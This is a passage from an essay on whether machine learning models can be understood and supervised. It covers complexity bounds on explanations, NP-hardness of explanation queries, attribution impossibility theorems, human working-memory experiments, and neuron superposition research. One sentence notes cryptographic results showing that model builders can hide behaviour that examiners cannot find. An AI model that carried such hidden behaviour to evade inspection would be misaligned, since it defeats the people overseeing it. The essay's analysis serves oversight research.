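This conclusion assumes that nobody can understand a text that is too long to read, such as a file of a billion weights. A long text might be easy to understand if it were regular, but Suzuki and Wang argue that it would then have a short equivalent. They also assume that the correct answers to real questions are complex. They cannot measure this complexity, and their only evidence for it is that text generation worked poorly until large models arrived.

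The theorem sets only a weak lower limit on the length of an explanation for a single answer. A program can always print an answer by quoting it, so C(y|x) is never much greater than the answer's length. If a lender's model answers yes or no, that length is one bit, and the inequality places no constraint on the explanation. If a chatbot's reply fills a page, the lower limit is not much more than a page, which anyone can read.

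Suzuki and Wang point out that an explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long as the explanation for any single question. Applying their argument to many questions at once gives a much larger bound. Suppose a model can output a million telephone numbers, each made of ten random digits. Together the numbers take about 33 million bits. A complete explanation of the model has to contain them, because otherwise a program could use the explanation to print the numbers while being shorter than they allow. So premise 3 is true of any model that has memorised many unrelated facts, provided "some of its behaviour" means any detail at all. The explanation "it repeats the number from a memorised directory" omits nearly all of the 33 million bits, but a supervisor may not need them.

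The bound can require a long explanation when each question has a fixed answer and the answers can't be described more briefly than by listing them, as with telephone numbers. Random answers don't require one. If the correct answers are coin tosses, C(y|x) is high, but so is the first term, because no model can predict a coin toss with confidence.

Suzuki and Wang show in their Proposition 9 that a model can predict almost as well as the environment's true probabilities, P, and have a much shorter explanation. The complexity of P is therefore a poor measure of how long an explanation a good model needs. Suppose all the possible answers are numbered, and a model Q gives them the probabilities 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, using a one-line formula. P is identical except that a tiny amount of probability moves from the first answer to another whose number is enormous and patternless. Any complete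 description of P must identify that other answer, so choosing a suitable number can make the description arbitrarily long. Q omits this change but still predicts almost as well as P.

A model can therefore predict almost as well as the best possible model and have a much shorter faithful explanation. This is similar to the Rashomon effect. However, Proposition 9 only proves that such models exist, and nobody has shown that there is a simple model that predicts nearly as well as a language model. If P were the model in use, the formula for Q would also describe it slightly inaccurately.

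Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they deal only with completely faithful explanations, and leave limits on partly faithful ones to later work. They also put no limit on how long a program may run, so a model's description could count as short under their theorem even if it would take centuries to turn into predictions.

### The cost of finding an explanation

Even where a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. A problem is in the class *NP* if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is *NP-hard* if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for solving every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

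The counterfactual statements that Wachter and colleagues recommended raise the question of whether changing at most k of an applicant's answers can reverse a model's decision. A supervisor can check a proposed set of changes by running the model once, but finding one that works may require a long search. With 500 yes-or-no answers, there are about 255 billion ways to change exactly five, and trying them all would take about three days at a million runs per second. Trying every way to change exactly ten would take almost eight million years.

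For a weighted sum, the supervisor needs no such search. She ranks the answers by how far changing each would move the score towards the other decision, then changes the top k. A decision tree is also easy, because she can take each path that leads to the other decision and count how many of the applicant's answers conflict with it. In a neural network, the effect of one change can depend on all the others. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for networks that use ReLU, deciding whether changing at most k answers can reverse the decision is NP-complete. This is hard because such a network can encode a logical puzzle and output yes only for a solution, so finding out whether any change produces a yes means finding out whether the puzzle can be solved.

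They analysed three other questions. The first two concern *sufficient reasons*. A sufficient reason is a set of the applicant's answers that fixes the decision whatever her other answers are. The first question is which sufficient reason is smallest, and the second is whether a given set of answers is sufficient. The third is how many of the possible applicants who share some fixed answers the model accepts. The first column gives their results for decision diagrams, which include decision trees as a special case.

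| Question | Decision diagrams | Weighted sums | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can k changes reverse the decision? | quick | quick | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k answers? | NP-complete | quick | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set of answers a sufficient reason? | quick | quick | coNP-complete |
| How many applicants with these answers are accepted? | quick | #P-complete | #P-complete |

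A coNP-complete problem is as hard as an NP-complete one, but its "no" answers, rather than its "yes" answers, have quickly checkable evidence. Most computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete problems are even harder.

Every question in the table is at least as hard to answer for networks as for the other models. This agrees with the common view that networks are harder to interpret, although Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability. Some questions can be hard to answer even for a readable model. Counting accepted applicants exactly, for example, is as hard for a weighted sum as for a network. In practice, a supervisor would run the model on 10,000 random applicants and estimate the proportion accepted to within about one percentage point, which is usually good enough.

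The third question matters most to a supervisor who wants a guarantee. The claim "This applicant was refused because of her missed payments, whatever else she had told us" covers every possible set of other answers. One counterexample disproves it, but there is no known fast method that can confirm it for every network. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) studies the same kind of problem in decision trees, rule sets and rule lists, because an explanation can be hard to compute even when a model's logic is fully accessible.

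Many lenders use tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees to make one prediction. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) reports that for a fixed number of trees, one can quickly find a sufficient reason from which no answer can be dropped, but finding the smallest sufficient reason remains hard. Even for the easier task, the exponent in the running time may rise with the number of trees. If the time grew as the size of a tree raised to the number of trees, three trees of 1,000 nodes would take a billion steps, and 100 such trees would take 10^300.

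Researchers often look inside a network for a *circuit*, a part that accounts for a particular behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), proved that many versions of this search are intractable, some even when an approximate answer is enough. They also found more modest versions that a computer can solve quickly.

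### What an attribution score leaves open

Because exact answers take a lot of computation, practitioners often use *attribution* methods, which score each input variable for its contribution to one prediction. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the prediction with a baseline, such as the average over the training data or an input of all zeros. Both have two properties that sound desirable. They are *complete*, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction, and *linear*, meaning that if a model adds up separate effects of its variables, each variable gets the score it would get on its own.

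*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method with both properties can be guaranteed to beat random guessing at inferring how the prediction would change if a variable changed. The result applies to any class of models rich enough to contain the necessary counterexamples, including ordinary ReLU networks. It does not apply to weighted sums, for which most attribution methods give the right answer.

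A model with one variable is enough to show the problem. Let x be income in units of £30,000, let the baseline be an income of zero, and compare these two models for an applicant with x = 1:

f(x) = x

g(x) = the smaller of 3x and 4 − 3x

Models f and g both give 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant. Income is the only variable, so completeness requires its score to be 1 − 0 = 1 in both models. But if her income rises by a tenth, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.7. An applicant who learns that income contributed +1 to the output still does not know whether earning more would help her. A score of zero can also mislead. If a model outputs the smaller of 2x and 2 − 2x, its output is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so income gets a score of 0 even though the output is falling steeply at x = 1.

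Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took scores close to zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's measure of patient survival. The theorem shows that the scores alone could not establish this, though the researchers may still have been right about those criteria.

Running the model at x = 1 and x = 1.1 answers the applicant's question. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then running the model many times to find out, which they report can work better than complicated attribution methods. Their theorem therefore limits what a supervisor can learn from a list of scores, which she may have received from the builder, but not what she can learn from the model itself. With full access to the weights, she can run any test she likes, but tests that vary several inputs together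 bring back the search problem.

### When the worst case matters

Most of these proofs concern the worst case. NP-hardness means that if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method is quick on every network, though one could still be quick on nearly all the networks that banks train. Engineers routinely solve large NP-hard scheduling problems because the ones they meet have helpful structure. Trained networks may have such structure too, since they have learned regularities in data, but someone has to test this network by network.

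Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on eight standard datasets of tables and images, and found that they could fail on average, not only in the worst case. This is some evidence that the theorem matters for SHAP in practice, even if nobody would train a model like g.

A negligible error rate doesn't help when somebody can choose the worst case, as the fraudster with the list of exceptions could. A builder who wants a model to pass inspection has even more control, because he chooses the weights. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that builders of some kinds of model can hide behaviour that no efficient examiner can find, even with full access to the weights.

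## Experiments on how much of a model people can follow

The proofs in the last section measure an explanation by its length in bits or by the time a computer needs to find it. They don't address premise 2 of the argument, that a person can hold only a few quantities in mind at once. Psychologists have studied this limit since the 1950s, and more recently computer scientists have tested what people can do with working models.

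### From seven items to four

The estimate that Rudin cites, seven items give or take two, comes from the psychologist George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven* (1956). The paper reviews tests in which people hear a list once and repeat it back. They could repeat about nine binary digits, or about five short English words. A word drawn from a list of 1,000 carries about ten bits of information and a binary digit carries one, so the five words held more than five times as much information as the nine digits. Miller concluded that memory limits the number of *chunks*, units that a person has learned to treat as one item, and hardly limits how much each chunk contains.

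People can therefore remember more by making bigger chunks. Miller describes how another psychologist, Sidney Smith, trained himself to hear binary digits in groups and rename each group. In groups of three, 101 becomes 5 and 000 becomes 0, so the eighteen digits 101000100111001110 shrink to 504716. After long practice with larger groups, Smith could repeat about 40 binary digits without error. Volunteers who had studied the codes for only five or ten minutes also improved, but by less than expected from the size of the groups. Miller thought they were still translating each group consciously and lost the next one while doing it.

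Nelson Cowan argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) that seven was only a rough estimate and that the real limit averages about four chunks. The lower figure appears when experimenters stop people from rehearsing the list or merging its items. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes one such experiment, in which people recalled about three chunks whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair of words. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, the psychologist Pascual-Leone objected that Cowan had counted facts but not the mental operations that people also keep active, and that including them would bring the total closer to seven. The difference between four and seven matters little to someone trying to follow a model with 500 variables.

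### Interactions of four and five variables

A limit on how many items a person can hold in mind matters for interactions, but hardly for a purely additive score, which a person can read one weight at a time. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, proposed that the strain on human thought depends on how many things a person must relate to one another at once. Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007), in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, later suggested that this limit on reasoning is related to the limit on memory.

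Graeme Halford and three colleagues measured the limit on reasoning directly in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They showed bar graphs of invented data on everyday topics, such as preferences for cakes, to 30 academic staff and graduate students who were used to interpreting this kind of data. For each graph, participants had to complete a sentence so that it described the data correctly.

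Suppose people rate fresh chocolate cake 6 and frozen chocolate cake 5, but fresh carrot cake 8 and frozen carrot cake 4. They prefer fresh cake by 1 point for chocolate and 4 points for carrot. The 3-point difference between those preferences is a two-way interaction, which takes four bars to show on a graph. If icing changes that 3 to some other number, the interaction is three-way, and the reader has to compare two differences between differences across eight bars. Each further variable doubles the number of bars and adds another layer of comparison. Halford's team chose such problems because solving them requires considering every variable. They also kept the amount of material nearly constant, for example by comparing one four-way problem, with sixteen bars, to two three-way problems with eight bars each.

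Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions the participants did no better than chance. Their confidence also dropped as the problems grew. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news article about the experiment, quotes comments such as "I kept losing information". In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford warned that an overloaded worker may simplify the task, leave some information out, and make the wrong decision.

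Thirty people is a small sample, but they were well qualified for the task, so inexperience with graphs does not explain the result. The number of variables cannot be the whole explanation either. The neuron described earlier, which outputs 1 only if all 500 answers are yes, is an interaction among 500 variables, but anybody can understand it because the word "all" describes the entire pattern. Halford's team deliberately used unfamiliar problems, for which participants had no such word. Their limit of about four variables therefore applies to interactions that people have not learned to recognise as a single pattern.

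### Apartment prices with and without the weights

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of showing people a model's weights. In four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of Manhattan with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum without interactions. One version used two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the predictions. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment but one, so the groups with a model differed mainly in how the researchers presented it. The first two experiments also included a group with no model.

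| What participants saw | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Two variables, weights shown | 248 | 150 |
| Two variables, weights hidden | 247 | 147 |
| Eight variables, weights shown | 247 | 150 |
| Eight variables, weights hidden | 256 | 151 |
| No model | 252 | 152 |

Participants practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those with a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

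Asking people to guess the model's prediction tests simulatability. People who saw two weights did best, as the researchers had expected. People who saw eight weights did worse than people who saw none, although they had everything they needed to calculate the prediction exactly. The researchers noticed this second result only when they went back over the data, so it is weaker evidence than a result predicted in advance, but it appeared in both experiments.

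Seeing the weights also didn't lead people to follow the model when they should have. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions. People shown a model with two visible weights departed from its predictions about as much as people shown one with eight hidden weights, even though in the first experiment those who saw the weights reported more confidence in their model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

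The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the three bathrooms in an invented one-bedroom apartment added $1,050,000 to its predicted price. People who saw the weights could have noticed that nobody would pay that much for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment, yet they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who did not see them. For the other apartment, a real one with two bathrooms, seeing the weights did not significantly change how far people departed from the prediction, but people who saw them estimated the actual price less accurately. People without a model came closer to that price than people with one.

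Manhattan prices might have confused participants from elsewhere, so the researchers divided the prices by ten in the second experiment and got much the same results. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price on their own before they knew there would be a model. Those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth experiment, the researchers returned to the original procedure but showed some participants added text that pointed out the unusual apartments. For those participants, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

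Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the odd apartment because the model's weights overloaded them with information. If so, a supervisor can avoid the harm by looking at the case before the model, or by having software flag unusual cases. This would be harder with 500 variables, because somebody would first have to work out which combinations are odd, whereas anyone can see that three bathrooms are odd for a one-bedroom apartment.

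The study measured what people do with a visible formula, but they may be capable of doing much better. Everyone in the first two experiments received a flat $2.50, so nobody earned more by multiplying the numbers out.

### Longer rules and slower answers

Other researchers have asked people to work through models of different lengths. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) used decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. A bank's decision set might include "if the applicant has missed a payment and rents her home, refuse". The researchers varied the number of lines, the length of each line, the number of times a condition recurred, and the number of new concepts. They could spell out a concept every time or define it once at the top. For example, the bank could define "unsettled" as "under two years at this address and in a new job" and use that word in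 its rules. The researchers expected such definitions to save readers time.

An earlier report, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), found the opposite, that defining new concepts consistently slowed people down. Every other kind of complexity also slowed them, and extra lines had the largest effect. Accuracy changed much less. People also rated the more complex explanations as less satisfactory. Miller's volunteers had the same trouble with their codes, because a chunk that somebody else has defined takes effort to use until the reader has practised.

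These results are milder than Halford's, since people still got their answers when the rules grew longer. A reader can check rules one at a time but has to grasp all the variables in a five-way interaction at once. If complexity only adds time, a supervisor can manage it up to a point. A model with 500 variables and all their pairs would take about 174 hours for one applicant, which is very long but not impossible.

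### Reading too much into an explanation

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, compared a complete model with three kinds of partial explanation. They showed 200 participants in the United Kingdom models that predicted a person's risk of a chronic disease. For 101 participants, the model was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, with seven variables such as glucose and body mass index. For the other 99, it was a decision tree with three variables. The complete model was presented as either the formula with a table of its weights or a drawing of the tree. The partial explanations were a bar chart of each variable's overall importance, a plot of how the prediction changed with two of the variables, and a counterfactual statement of the kind Wachter and colleagues recommend.

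For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained the answer to one of the statements. On that statement, the share of correct answers was:

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Plot of two variables | 85% |
| Importance chart | 68% |
| Counterfactual statement | 53% |
| Complete model | 50% |

Participants would also have scored about 50% by guessing, because the researchers chose at random whether to show a true or a false version of the statement. The ranking is less certain, because each explanation needed its own questions. Xuan and colleagues tried to make the questions equally hard, but working out a prediction from a formula probably takes more effort than reading it off a plot.

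The correct answer to the other statement was always that the explanation didn't give enough information to judge it. Participants did badly on this with every explanation, and even with the counterfactual statements, where they did best, only 39% answered correctly. Many people who saw the importance chart thought it showed whether a variable raised or lowered someone's risk, but the bars showed only how much the variable mattered. People who saw a decision tree tended to assume that the variable at the top was the most important, which isn't necessarily true.

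People who read too much into the importance chart or the complete model were also more confident than those who recognised its limits. Halford's participants knew when they were confused, but a supervisor who misreads a simple chart may not realise it.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the easiest explanations are the most misleading, but their figures only partly support this. In their main statistical test, people did not over-read the importance chart or the plot detectably more often than the complete model. The counterfactual statements were the only ones people clearly over-read less often. The safer conclusion is that most people read too much into all four.

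Most of these participants were laypeople, with about 79% reporting little or no knowledge of machine learning, and they took about 13 minutes on average to complete the questionnaire. Those with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics correctly answered an average of 2.74 of the four questions about an explanation's contents, compared with 2.46 for the rest. Professionals make similar mistakes. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) cites research by Kaur and colleagues which found that data scientists often misuse interpretability tools and trust the results too much. Because these tools produce simple explanations, the finding shows that people misread summaries of a model, but it doesn't test whether they can understand the weights.

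### From eight variables to thousands

No one in these experiments had to read the weights of a model with more than eight variables, and none of the experiments involved a language model. Applying their results to models with thousands of variables, or billions of weights, is an extrapolation, and some parts of it are safer than others.

People struggled to simulate a model with eight weights and no interactions, and more weights can only make the calculation longer, so we can safely conclude that nobody will simulate a large model unaided. We can be less sure that disclosing a large model would make people worse at noticing its mistakes. In the apartment experiments, showing people the weights seems to have had this effect because they tried to read them. Someone who receives a file of a billion weights won't try, and is in much the same position as the participants who saw no weights.

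The participants also differed from supervisors. They had minutes, while an examiner may have months, and most had no training. They could not run the model on cases of their own choosing, as anyone with full access to the weights can. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to what a professional examiner could achieve. Trials in which expert teams investigate a complete model with their own software are a better guide. The experiments do establish that disclosing a model, even a very small one, is not enough to make the people who receive it understand it.

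### Grouping, pencils and time

An examiner might come to understand a model one part at a time, as an accountant learns a tax code. Halford's theory allows for this. *Planning Following Stroke*, which applies the theory to planning in stroke patients, describes two ways to make a mental task less demanding. One is to divide it into steps and do them one after another. The other is chunking, or treating several related quantities as one. For example, velocity is distance divided by time, but a driver reads it as a single number on a dial.

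While the driver thinks of velocity as one chunk, she loses sight of how it depends on distance and time. She can read her speed from the dial, but not how much sooner she would have to arrive to have averaged ten miles an hour more. She can go back to the formula when she needs to work that out. Experts in many fields move between the whole and its parts like this.

A reader can also use a pencil to calculate the four-way cake interaction, adding eight of the bars and subtracting the other eight. This takes about a minute and hardly any memory. A ten-way interaction takes 1,024 numbers and a twenty-way interaction more than a million, but software can handle those. The result is a single number, and the reader still has to work out what it means for an applicant. Halford's participants had to put the interaction into words, which is closer to what a supervisor needs.

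Working in a team may also help people follow a model. Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and found that interpreting a model often involves people in different roles, who compare their ideas of how it behaves. A team can divide up a model that no single member could follow, provided the model can be split into parts that make sense separately.

Some models do and some don't, and the number of variables does not settle which. Let a and b be an applicant's yes-or-no answers to two questions about work, and c and d her answers to two questions about housing, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Consider this model:

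y = (a + b) × (c + d)

A reader can add up the work answers, add up the housing answers and multiply the totals. She never needs to think about all four answers at once, and she loses nothing by grouping them. Now consider another:

y = a × c + b × d

The same two totals are no longer enough to predict the model's output. An applicant who answers yes only to a and c gets 1, and an applicant who answers yes only to a and d gets 0, though both have one yes about work and one about housing. Grouping a with c and b with d would make this model as easy as the first. But each of those groups combines questions from different headings on the form, so a reader who relied on her knowledge of work and housing would miss them.

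She could try all three ways of splitting four variables into two pairs, but there are about 2 × 10^566 ways to split 500 variables into 250 pairs, and the right groups may not be pairs. Experts learn their chunks through years of practice with tax codes, engines or chess positions that people designed or had already learned to describe. Training produces the groupings inside a neural network without anyone designing them, so an examiner has to find them before she can practise using them.

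## Whether single neurons can be read

An examiner who wants to understand a network one part at a time has to start with parts that training has already formed, and neurons are the obvious candidates. A neuron in a language model may have thousands of incoming weights, but it outputs a single number. If that number meant "this text mentions Colorado", the examiner could ignore the weights, as a driver can ignore distance and time when she reads her speed. Neuron A in the exclusive-or network has a plain meaning of this kind, because it counts the agencies that have confirmed the address. Researchers have long disagreed about whether neurons in large networks do too.

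### Cats, cars and superposition

*Zoom In*, a 2020 study by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, described a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. They later found such neurons in language models too, including one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Someone who sees that neuron fire (take a large value) can't tell which of the four caused it.

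The leading explanation was superposition. By spreading each internal feature over several neurons, a network could store more features than it has neurons. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues developed the idea using very small networks. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but the network needs to represent three features, which are rain, chess and France. It can give each feature its own pattern of values:

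| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 0 |
| Chess | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| France | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Plotted on graph paper, these patterns are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. The next layer tests whether a text is about chess by multiplying the two neurons' values by the numbers in the chess row and adding the results. For a text about chess alone, this gives 0.25 + 0.76, or about 1. The other two rows each give about −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. The network therefore recovers three features from two neurons.

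This arrangement causes errors when features occur together. A text about rain and chess produces the values 0.5 and 0.87, so each of the two features reads 0.5 instead of 1. A text about all three features produces zeros, just like a text about none of them. But if each feature appears independently in 1% of texts, a given pair appears together in only one text in 10,000, so these errors are rare. The networks trained in 2022 fit even more features into the same number of neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of this research, describes two neurons that held five concepts. Larger layers have room for far more patterns that barely interfere with one another.

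Neuron 2 in the table rises for chess and falls for France, so it looks polysemantic. But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, so inferring superposition from polysemanticity is less reliable than the reverse. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post, lists three ways this can happen. The simplest is a rotation. If rain is the pattern (0.71, 0.71) and chess is (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features, even though two neurons can represent two features without superposition.

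### A second network to untangle the first

If superposition is common, researchers should look for patterns across neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to find them. It learns a long list of patterns, usually many more than there are neurons, and learns to rebuild the first network's values from as few of them as possible. Researchers then name each pattern after looking at the texts that activate it. For example, a good sparse autoencoder would represent the values −0.5 and 0.87 as "1 × chess".

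Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) describes using the method to find millions of internal features in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. One was a combination of neurons that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers turned this feature up, the model brought the bridge into most of its answers. Asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The experiment shows that the feature affects what the model writes, which giving it a plausible name would not have shown.

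The optimism had faded by 2025, according to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Different teams extracted different features from the same model. A feature researchers labelled "God" might also fire on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection to religion. The features mostly did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection.

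Sparse autoencoders were also inaccurate. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original values at one layer, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate is an extrapolation and concerns the sparse autoencoders of its time. But it means that an examiner who read every feature correctly would have understood a noticeably worse model than the one she was supposed to examine.

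Researchers had already tried describing neurons directly, with discouraging results. In 2023 Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that used one language model to describe each neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller language model, based on texts that activated the neuron. The researchers tested how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' values. By their most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. In the same year, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

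### The cat-and-car neuron again

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued that he and others had misread the evidence for superposition, and that researchers can study neurons directly. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. He now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability.

He begins with the cat-and-car neuron, which he now thinks detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also reacts to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. "V shapes" is a better description than "cats and cars" because it covers the flames and pool tables and explains why a fox's face activates the neuron but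 a dobermann's does not.

Cammarata also disputes an example from *Zoom In*, a group of neurons that had seemed to show superposition being created. A car feature appeared to spread into several dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. He reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published example that appears to show superposition being created.

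He then retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, leaving its size and training data unchanged. He found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer were interpretable, compared with almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. A small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large version had separate neurons for particular kinds. This counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons forces networks to mix unrelated things, which predicts that the smallest versions would be the most mixed.

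This is Cammarata's best evidence against superposition, because he changed the supposed cause and the expected effect did not appear. But he judged which neurons were legible himself, and he already favoured one answer. Also, InceptionV1 only has to sort pictures into about a thousand categories. A language model has to store far more facts, so it may be under more pressure to share neurons.

Cammarata proposes *recursive generalization* as the explanation for most of the remaining polysemantic neurons. In this account, a neuron starts with one meaning during training and develops related meanings, which can lead to further ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the first and last meanings were unrelated. Cammarata says the idea first appeared in OpenAI's 2021 paper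 *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks*, which described similar families of meaning in the image model CLIP. One CLIP neuron responded to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man.

Cammarata also came across a neuron in a large language model that mostly fired on "pr", but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words in both. This case, which the blogger thezvi highlights in *I Can See Everything*, shows that a neuron can look polysemantic because the observer doesn't know enough.

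### How many neurons have one job

Cammarata did a preliminary audit of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron in this model can take large positive or large negative values, which push the output in opposite directions, and he counts each sign, or *pole*, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, and about 7% have two related functions. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

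Counting poles instead of whole neurons changes the result. In the example with rain, chess and France, the positive pole of neuron 1 means rain and its negative pole means either chess or France. The positive pole of neuron 2 means chess and its negative pole means France. Three of the four poles have a single meaning, although the two neurons hold three features in superposition. A high share of single-meaning poles therefore does not rule out superposition, but it still helps an examiner, who mainly needs to know what a pole means when it is active.

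The figure also depends on what counts as one job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. According to IBTimes UK, Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, helps to explain the disagreement. It finds that researchers use at least five different tests of whether a unit has a single meaning:

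- it fires on a coherent set of inputs
- it reliably detects one particular concept
- a short description covers its behaviour
- it plays a single causal role in the model
- nobody can split it into smaller components

A unit can pass one test and fail another. The "do it yourself" neuron has a short description, and its inputs are coherent to anyone who knows how it developed. But it doesn't reliably detect the letters "iy", and someone could reasonably split it into a spelling part and a home-improvement part. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on such choices and on how many of the weaker activations one includes. He mentions a Donald Trump neuron that also responds, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people around Trump, and whether it has one function or three is partly a matter of taste.

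thezvi warns that the 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023. The models are different, the tools are now far better, and the earlier project measured how well a description predicted a neuron's values, while the audit counts how many main jobs a pole has. A closer comparison comes from GPT-2 XL itself. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata re-examined a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons and now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning.

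With 500 neurons, chance alone would move that figure by about four percentage points either way, so the sample is large enough. Because the comparison holds the model fixed, it shows that much of the earlier failure came from something other than the network. It does not show how much of the improvement came from better tools and how much from a more generous test. If 70% is right, about 92,000 neurons in a small model from 2019 still lack one main meaning.

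### Descriptions that predict

A stricter approach is to write down what a neuron does and then check whether the description predicts its behaviour. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Cammarata co-wrote the study, so it isn't an independent check of his essay. Goodfire, which published it on 10 November, also has a commercial interest in the result. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026.

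To find out which of a neuron's values matter, Tigges and colleagues first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' values to zero on each pass through the network. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They concluded that neurons have most of their influence at the extremes, roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of their values. If so, an examiner could usually ignore a neuron's weak responses, which are often confusing.

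A 2.9% rise in loss is small but not negligible. If the loss were 2.0, it would rise to 2.058, and the perplexity would rise from about 7.4 to 7.8. As Bushnaq warned about sparse autoencoders, even a small rise can undo a lot of training, because the better a model already is, the more training it takes to reduce the loss further. A neuron that is weak on one text can be strong on the next, so the experiment doesn't show that 92.2% of neurons are useless.

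The researchers then grouped each neuron's strong activations into *modes*, according to which other neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but found that even these had few enough modes to list.

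Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and described them in ordinary language. The researchers gave these descriptions to another model and set it several tasks.

In the detection test, the model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is easy because a description such as "ships" will separate a passage about the *Titanic* from a random recipe, but may not separate it from a passage about ferries. The figure is also less impressive for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the model makes errors on 5% of passages of either kind. In 100,000 passages, the model would correctly identify 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires, and wrongly flag 4,995 others.

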